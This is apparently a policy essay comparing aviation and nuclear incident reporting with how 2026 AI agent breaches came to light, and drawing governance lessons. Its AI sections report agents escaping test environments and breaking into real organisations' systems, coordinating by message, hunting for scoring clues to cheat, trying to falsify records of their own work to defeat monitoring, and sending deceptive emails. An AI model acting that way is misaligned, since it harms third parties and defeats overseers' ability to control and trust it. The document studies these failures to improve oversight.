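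The Safety Board works much more publicly than ASRS. It names the airline and publishes its findings, but the people involved still have some protection. The Board releases transcripts of cockpit recordings rather than the audio, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. A crash can rarely be kept quiet anyway, so publicity does less to discourage reporting.

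The Safety Board is independent but has no power to enforce its recommendations. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, it recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in similar holds. The FAA refused because of the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing 110 people, and the FAA then required the equipment. Because the Board had published its recommendation, there was a public record of the FAA's refusal, which helped investigators assign responsibility after the crash.

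### Event reports from nuclear plants

Federal rules require American nuclear plant operators to report the most important events to the NRC, which publishes the reports with the name of the plant. The plants have no confidential system like ASRS for these events. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had many reports but no systematic way to learn from them.

In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to review plants' event reports. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose analysis of misleading water levels had gone unheeded before the Three Mile Island accident. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama failed to insert fully during a shutdown because water had collected in a tank that should have been empty. Michelson's office studied the failure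 within weeks and found wider weaknesses in the design.

Since 1984 the NRC has also required more informative reports. An operator must explain the event clearly enough for an engineer who does not know the plant to understand it, give the cause, list earlier similar events and describe what it will do to prevent another. A label such as "valve malfunction", which the NRC had used for the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, would no longer be enough. An operator now has 60 days to submit the report. Although these reports are public, the NRC usually treats minor violations more leniently if the operator found and corrected them itself.

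The law can make an operator submit a report, but it can't ensure that the report is frank, because the company still writes the first account of its own failure and knows that opponents may read it. The law also doesn't guarantee that the regulator will keep analyzing the reports. The NRC abolished Michelson's old office in 1999 and divided its work among other offices. After workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, the agency's own review recommended that it make better use of operating experience. There is no proof that the old office would have caught the problem, but the NRC had to rebuild some of what it had dispersed.

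According to the NRC's *Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, the agency had traditionally released more information than the law required. After the attacks of September 2001, it became more cautious about releasing details that could help an attacker.

### The industry's private inspectors

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and every U.S. nuclear plant operator belongs to it. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards above the NRC's minimum. It also analyses events that might recur elsewhere, but it cannot fine a company or close a reactor.

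Joseph Rees studied how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets results in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. INPO grades the plants, and its president announced the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting. Executives who cared little about a regulator's paperwork were embarrassed to do badly in front of people they knew. Most utilities at the time had regional monopolies, so they could help another company run its reactor without losing customers to it.

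Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible company's own insurance, so a badly run plant is a financial risk to every other operator.

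INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure had not led its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make lasting improvements. In March 1987 the NRC investigated a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was the real problem. The chairman and the president left in early 1988.

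INPO did not cause the shutdown, and its private criticism achieved little until the NRC's order made it very expensive to ignore. Rees likewise concluded that INPO's influence depended on the government regulator behind it. But INPO could tell a board that it had the wrong chief executive, which is much harder for a regulator like the NRC than citing a broken rule.

Experience in the chemical industry also suggests that peer pressure needs to be backed by inspections or penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American chemical companies in the industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. At the time, the programme did not have outside inspectors or expel members who broke its rules. INPO had graded inspections, a shared insurer and far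 fewer members to watch, so it might have done better than Responsible Care even with a weak regulator, but there is little reason to think that shame alone would have been enough.

Nuclear plants became more reliable after 1979. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO and the NRC both changed their methods over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

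Private inspection may also weaken public regulation. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar work. Over two years, it had also issued roughly 180 public warnings to the industry and cancelled about 12 others because INPO had already sent its members confidential ones. One of the cancelled warnings concerned three plants that had set the same type of relief valve incorrectly.

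The operators still got the warning, so this probably did not affect detection much. But the public did not learn that the NRC considered the valve a possible problem at other plants too. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices whether or not INPO had already told the industry.

### Critical Mass and the right to secrecy

INPO had been giving the NRC its analyses of events on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1984 Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group that Ralph Nader had founded, requested these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential business information.

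Under a 1974 precedent, the government could keep such information secret if releasing it would probably make similar information harder for the government to obtain, or if it would seriously harm the company's competitive position. When the law required a company to supply the information, courts presumed that releasing it would not make similar information harder to obtain.

INPO and the NRC argued that plant workers, who had given INPO candid comments, would say less if opponents of nuclear power could read them, and that INPO might stop sharing its work. Critical Mass replied that the NRC could use its legal powers to demand the reports, so it did not need to promise secrecy to get INPO's cooperation. The group also warned that agencies and companies could hide safety information by agreeing to treat it as voluntarily submitted.

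In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The court kept the old test for information that companies must provide, but created a simpler one for information they volunteer. The government could withhold voluntary information if the company would not normally release it to the public. The majority also held that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

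Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. She preferred the existing test, which required a judge to consider what harm disclosure would do. The new rule let INPO win without proving the chilling argument, that workers would stop talking if the reports were disclosed, so the case is poor evidence that INPO needed the right to secrecy it established.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which concerned a newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information that companies must give the government. Information can now count as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. A 2016 law requires agencies to release exempt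 information unless they can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts have had to work out how to apply that requirement alongside the Court's ruling.

Nuclear event reports remain public despite the change. Operators submit them knowing that the NRC will publish them, so they can hardly claim to keep the contents private. The change matters more for information a company gives a regulator beyond the published report.

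### Who learns what

The American systems divide the facts among different people.

| Channel | Who gets the full account | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA's analysts, who then remove identities | Selected reports without names, newsletters and research |
| Safety Board investigation | The investigators | The airline's name, the findings and the recommendations, but not cockpit sound recordings |
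| Nuclear event report | The NRC | The plant's name, the event, its cause and the planned repairs |
| INPO event analysis | Nuclear operators and the NRC | Nothing from INPO, though the plant's own event report may be public |
| INPO plant evaluation | The plant's owner, and NRC inspectors who may read it but not keep it | Nothing |

NASA publishes hazards without identifying the people involved, whereas INPO shares both only with the industry and its regulator. NASA's compromise is easier in aviation because a report about an unnamed crew could concern any of thousands of flights. There are so few nuclear plants that a detailed description of a fault often identifies the plant and sometimes the shift.

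Fear of exposure is a good reason to conceal which operator admitted a mistake. It is a weaker reason to conceal years of poor grades for a company's management, because INPO's evaluators can see much of the management's performance for themselves and companies cannot easily refuse them entry. INPO's opinion of Philadelphia Electric would have been more useful to residents near Peach Bottom than the name of any sleeping operator. Since 2000 the NRC has partly filled this gap by publishing its own colour-coded assessments of each plant, which use inspection findings and performance data rather than what workers told INPO in confidence.

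## How AI failures have come to light

In 2026, AI agents being trained or tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The four companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. None of them intended its agents to attack a real organisation.

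These cases came out much less predictably than event reports from American nuclear plants. The public learned about the break-ins from a victim, two of the developers, a prime minister and two news organisations.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

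The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The company had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that its staff had already seen signs of trouble three times. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to similar behaviour during a test, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed two days later.

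OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the July problem did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. People had noticed the fault, but nobody connected the signs. The repair closed the route the agents had used but did not address the behaviour that had led them to look for one.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. The next day its investigators found stolen login details that Hugging Face had also identified, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

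### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed at the time.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the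 agency saw it.

Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. It rated the incident's impact "low", and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

The government was worried about publicity too. On 18 September a minister's aide asked whether OpenAI was going to announce the breach. The agency's security chief said he would seek the company's agreement to publish nothing about it without the government's consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, which weakened the case for keeping the flaw quiet until engineers had dealt with it.

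### One testing company and three developers

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April.

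Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an Israeli company running the tests. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In another, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company.

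The two victims Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had the evidence in its files for up to three or four months, and it acknowledged that closer monitoring or a more thorough review of the records could have revealed the problem sooner.

Meta's case became public when the news site The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark model had broken into an unnamed company's systems and changed them. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that there had been a breach and said that Irregular had told it about the problem (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, but did not say when the breach happened.

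Google took longer to disclose its breaches publicly. On 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. It had already told the companies. Google did not think the breaches warranted public disclosure because they had caused no harm and Gemini had stopped once it identified the systems as real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

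That is a weak reason to treat the breaches as unimportant, since even a harmless breach can be a warning. Google had a better argument for keeping them private. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July and later said it had fixed every known issue. The victims and the people who could repair the fault therefore knew about it without a public announcement. But without one, developers that used other testing companies could not learn from the breaches.

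### How long it took

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When victims or authorities were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July, after earlier signs from 26 May | Police by 16 July; Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
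| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Not disclosed | Irregular told Meta | Late July | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Not disclosed | By late July | Date not disclosed | 18 September |

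Some companies gave only the month, so the delays below are sometimes ranges. The figures for Anthropic are for its earliest breach.

| Case | Breach to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to telling the victim | Breach to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days, for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
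| Anthropic | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | 91 days at most | Unknown | 110–140 days |

The Medicare breach stayed out of public view for 97 days. OpenAI did not know about it for about 54 of those days, then knew for about 29 before telling Australia. The Australian government then had OpenAI's email for 14 days before telling the public. In Anthropic's case, nearly all the delay came before the company looked at its records. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay, but not the weeks or months when nobody was looking.

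The table includes only breaches that have been found and made public. Some that are still hidden will have much longer delays than those listed, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is.

It also leaves out some known cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. One of these incidents, a breach of the software-sharing service RubyGems, happened in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported a fourth break-in of its own.

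More cases may come to light, because OpenAI is reviewing tests going back to November 2025. It is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A rise in reported incidents during this search would not show that agents had become more dangerous, just as a rise in pilots' reports does not show that flying has become more dangerous.

### What outsiders added

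The disclosures in July set off a chain of discoveries. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI connect its own agents to the attack. OpenAI's public announcement then led Anthropic to review its tests. That review uncovered the problem at Irregular, which confidentially warned the other developers among its customers. OpenAI later searched its records and found the Medicare breach.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

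OpenAI emphasised that the agents had looked for the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could pass by cheating. This difference affects how to prevent another attack, since hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that was looking for scoring clues.

These records included the agents' written reasoning, which the victim did not have. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. But the agents' reasoning showed that some had recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and had joined in anyway.

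The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's earlier training problems and its planned repairs. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers stated that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI.

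The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Like the foreign experts who reviewed Chernobyl in 1986, they could test the developer's account but depended on its data.

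METR has since called for broader independent investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker first inquiry to give the public the basic facts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Claude Mythos 5 had invented online identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers during one of its tests, according to Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*. Anthropic had attributed its own three incidents mainly to the faulty test set-up, in which the models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges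 that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so that explanation does not cover this case.

Journalists made the faults at Meta and Google public but did not discover them. Google had apparently known of its case for about seven weeks and had decided not to announce it. Meta might have disclosed its case without The Information's report, but there is no way to know.

The Australian parliament obtained dates and explanations from OpenAI. At a hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, even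 if it has only partial information.

These outsiders depended heavily on what the developers had recorded and were willing to release. Hugging Face was the exception because it detected the attack from its own systems. Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic first reached had no such warning from their own systems.

### What the law requires

California has required frontier AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for developers that sign it.

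| | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Covers staff who manage the most serious risks; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
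| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Annual reports from the office | None in the Act, but the state's general labour law applies |
| EU, AI Act and code | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights, or to critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office "without undue delay"; under the code, within 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | No routine publication | The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |

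California's definition is so narrow that OpenAI could reasonably have concluded it did not have to report the Medicare breach to the state. The breach caused no known death or injury and did not come close to the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

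The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Some agents tried to falsify records of their own work, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scoring system rather than people. A regulator would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the danger was great enough.

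If the rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach at least two weeks before it emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August, the European code's five-day limit by 17 August and California's 15-day limit by 27 August. But even a prompt report to California or the EU might not have reached Australia, because these rules require developers to tell a regulator, not the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

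European law has another gap. Its duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may therefore not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, so the company could not argue that all of them fell outside the law. California's law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their internal models.

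SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is also limited. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. They can report to a manager with authority over the problem, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. An engineer who saw agents exchanging messages in May might not have known whether that was serious enough to qualify.

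Australia may go further, as its government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. For Australia to learn about another Medicare breach promptly, the rule would have to cover unauthorised access even when no one has been hurt.

### Voluntary promises

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The METR and Redwood researchers arrived after the attack, but an evaluator already working at OpenAI in May might have asked why agents were sending one another messages.

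Evaluators' independence depends on what they may see and whom they may tell. If a company can choose the records they see, end the arrangement or prevent publication, they will be much less independent than a government inspector. Access alone is not enough to detect failures, since inspectors stationed permanently at Davis-Besse did not recognise the signs of corrosion in the reactor's lid.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including all four whose agents had broken into other systems, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. An auditor could check whether anyone reviews test records, a check that would have been useful at Anthropic. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

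Four days earlier, the United States had announced that it would set up a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not help them find the agent, because governments can only share what they know. The Australian government, for example, did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI sent its email.

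### What public records miss

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the researchers had changed the criteria, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

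The index measures what companies publish, not how well they look for faults. A company could describe its training data in detail and still leave months of test records unread.

Public databases of AI incidents have a different problem. They rely mostly on news reports, so they could not have included the Gemini breaches before 18 September or the Medicare breach before 24 September. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the best-known databases. Its entry for 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers events between April and July. A trend plotted by entry date would put those breaches in the wrong month.

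Anyone counting the entries could also count the same breaches twice. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), filed on 10 August, groups cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and attributes them all to a badly configured test environment run by Irregular. That fits what Anthropic and Meta reported, but not the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses during OpenAI's own tests. An AI system wrote the summaries of both entries. To find out which safeguards had failed, a researcher would have to consult the companies' own accounts, where those exist.

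## Which lessons carry over to AI governance

OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, much as engineers had described the danger of a stuck valve before the Three Mile Island accident. Writers on AI have drawn such comparisons for more than a decade. A lesson from nuclear power or aviation is a good guide to AI policy only if the conditions that made it work there also hold for AI.

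### From Soviet reactors to AI companies

*Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a 2013 post on the online forum LessWrong, set out an "argument for hope" based on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. According to this argument, AI would probably show visible signs of danger in advance, and leaders would respond to them as they had to the risk of asteroid strikes. The post objected that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI would give no visible signs.

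The post asked for historical comparisons, and a commenter quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who counted at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl and argued that keeping them secret had left every similar plant vulnerable. This is good evidence that secrecy can hide warnings from the people who need them. The author's main worry, however, was about leaders who see a warning and do nothing, and Fukushima is a better example of that than the Soviet accidents.

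Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident that does visible but limited harm and pushes governments to act. Three Mile Island is the obvious precedent. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, roughly 45 percent were on each side. The accident took up 40 percent of television's evening news in its first week, partly because a hit film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened less than two weeks earlier. Earlier American reactor accidents, including some that killed people, had attracted far less attention. An AI accident might therefore change public opinion quickly, but the accidents that attract the most attention will not necessarily reveal the most dangerous faults.

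*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about arms races and treaties, but a newer group covers domestic safety regulation. Its proposals include requiring developers to prove that their risks stay below a preset limit and having a single outside body oversee them. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. She also reports other researchers' warning that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check how it would have gone under different rules.

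Saarinen (2026) is more pessimistic. *Invisible Risk* finds that the AI industry shares several features with the early nuclear industry, including technology that is hard to understand, international rivalry, weak regulation and suppressed warnings. Saarinen uses Chernobyl to argue that institutions, not chance, produce such catastrophes. The history of the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, supports that conclusion about the accident, but a single case cannot show how often the same conditions lead to disaster.

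Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, examine Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They argue that AI companies, under pressure to release products, treat each release without a disaster as proof that the next will be safe. They acknowledge that the evidence, such as safety researchers' resignations and repeated changes to company safety policies, would also fit companies that are learning. They suggest checking whether a company revises its policies after new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or after its competitors act, which would indicate drift. They leave that test to future research.

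### Someone has to be responsible for reading the warnings

The office that the NRC set up after Three Mile Island could find patterns in event reports because operators had to file them and because American reactors were similar enough for a failure at one plant to be a warning to others. Operators also had clear instructions about what to report. Ortega points out that the NRC's rules cover many events that came nowhere near causing harm, so operators don't have to wait for an injury or decide whether an event is important.

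AI systems are at least as similar to one another as reactors are. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and several developers used the same testing company in 2026. But there is no agreement on what developers should report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" requires harm. Google's three break-ins, which the company said were harmless, could qualify for the database but probably wouldn't meet the EU definition.

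Even counting incidents is difficult. If 700 agents join one attack, a regulator could record one incident or 700. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with whether an incident ends when the harm stops or when the developer fixes the system. But a regulator doesn't need a perfect definition. The NRC also had to choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold for precursor events. A list of specific events, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would avoid much of the argument about harm.

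Automatic monitoring won't remove the need for human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also warn that too many alerts can overwhelm the staff who check them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators who produce aviation's detailed records. Without investigators, a database can record that an agent broke into a company but can't explain why it happened.

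The case for a body that reads AI incident reports is strong because it is already technically possible to learn from incidents across companies, and governments could supply the missing reporting rule and analysts.

### Reviewers need data that the developer does not control

Outsiders could check nuclear companies' claims when they had physical evidence or the legal power to demand documents. French regulators could test the steel, and Japan's parliamentary commission could order officials to hand over files. Even at the 1986 Vienna meeting, the Soviet delegation released measurements that foreign analysts could use in their own models.

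Most of the evidence about an AI agent is on the developer's computers. Investigators can run the same model again thousands of times, which was impossible with Chernobyl's destroyed Unit 4 reactor. But they usually depend on the developer for the right version of the model and for the tools and instructions it had.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major companies already use commercially. But these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. A dishonest company could, for example, lie about which model it was running.

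Some researchers in Hatz's review would focus on computer chips, which inspectors can count much as they count nuclear material. Counting chips could help enforce a treaty limiting the size of AI systems, but it would do little to find faults, because the number of chips in a building doesn't show what an agent did with them.

A legal duty to keep agents' records, combined with a regulator's power to demand them, would come closer to the conditions that made nuclear inquiries effective. But the logs may contain users' private conversations, which reactor records rarely do. Removing names does not always protect users, since attackers can sometimes work out who they were. A regulator could reduce the problem by starting with records from training and testing, where the 2026 break-ins occurred and there are usually fewer private conversations.

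### Publicity and protected reporting with very few companies

In aviation, confidential reports reveal mistakes that only the crew may know about, while public investigations put pressure on airlines and regulators to correct known faults. Ansari concludes from aviation that AI governance should separate reporting from liability, and investigators from both operators and regulators. Both kinds of separation are possible in AI. Keeping reports anonymous is harder, because only a handful of companies could be the subject of a report about agents attacking a website during a test.

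It matters less that readers can guess the company if the purpose is to protect employees, because readers may not be able to tell which of its many employees wrote the report. Anonymity offers less protection when only a small team knew about the fault, so it would have to come with a promise against retaliation.

Aviation relies on pilots to report their own mistakes, but when an AI agent makes a mistake, it usually leaves a log that the developer can search without anyone having to confess. The concern that publicity discourages reporting is therefore a weaker reason to keep agents' behaviour secret than to protect pilots' reports. Protected reporting would be most useful for things the logs leave out, such as a manager's decision to ignore an alert.

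INPO has few members, as the AI industry does, so in that respect it is a closer model than aviation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, but emphasises that federal regulators provided an important check. AI companies do not yet have an equivalent regulator. They also compete for the same customers, unlike the regional utilities that founded INPO, so a company that told its rivals about a weakness could lose business. Still, they share an interest in preventing an accident that would turn the public against all of them. That may be enough for them to exchange warnings about attacks or faulty test set-ups, but it is less likely to make them criticise one another's management.

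### A regulator with expertise and independence

The 737 MAX shows that an experienced regulator can give up much of its independence. In 2018 and 2019, two of these aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by the agency's own engineers.

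AI developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. American law does not require them to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, whereas Boeing at least needed the FAA's approval to sell its aircraft.

Expertise is also harder to find in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear regulators could hire engineers who had learned about reactors at other utilities, and that knowledge stayed useful for decades. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to judge frontier AI mainly by building it, so outsiders fall further behind with each year of progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also reports a shortage of qualified auditors, but predicts that the supply will grow if there is enough demand, as happened with laboratories that test consumer products.

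The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable people. It has found serious misbehaviour in a leading model, and its researchers publish work on how to test such models. But the Institute is not a regulator, and Britain has not yet given it the kind of authority over AI that the NRC has over reactors.

### How much does it matter that models are not reactors?

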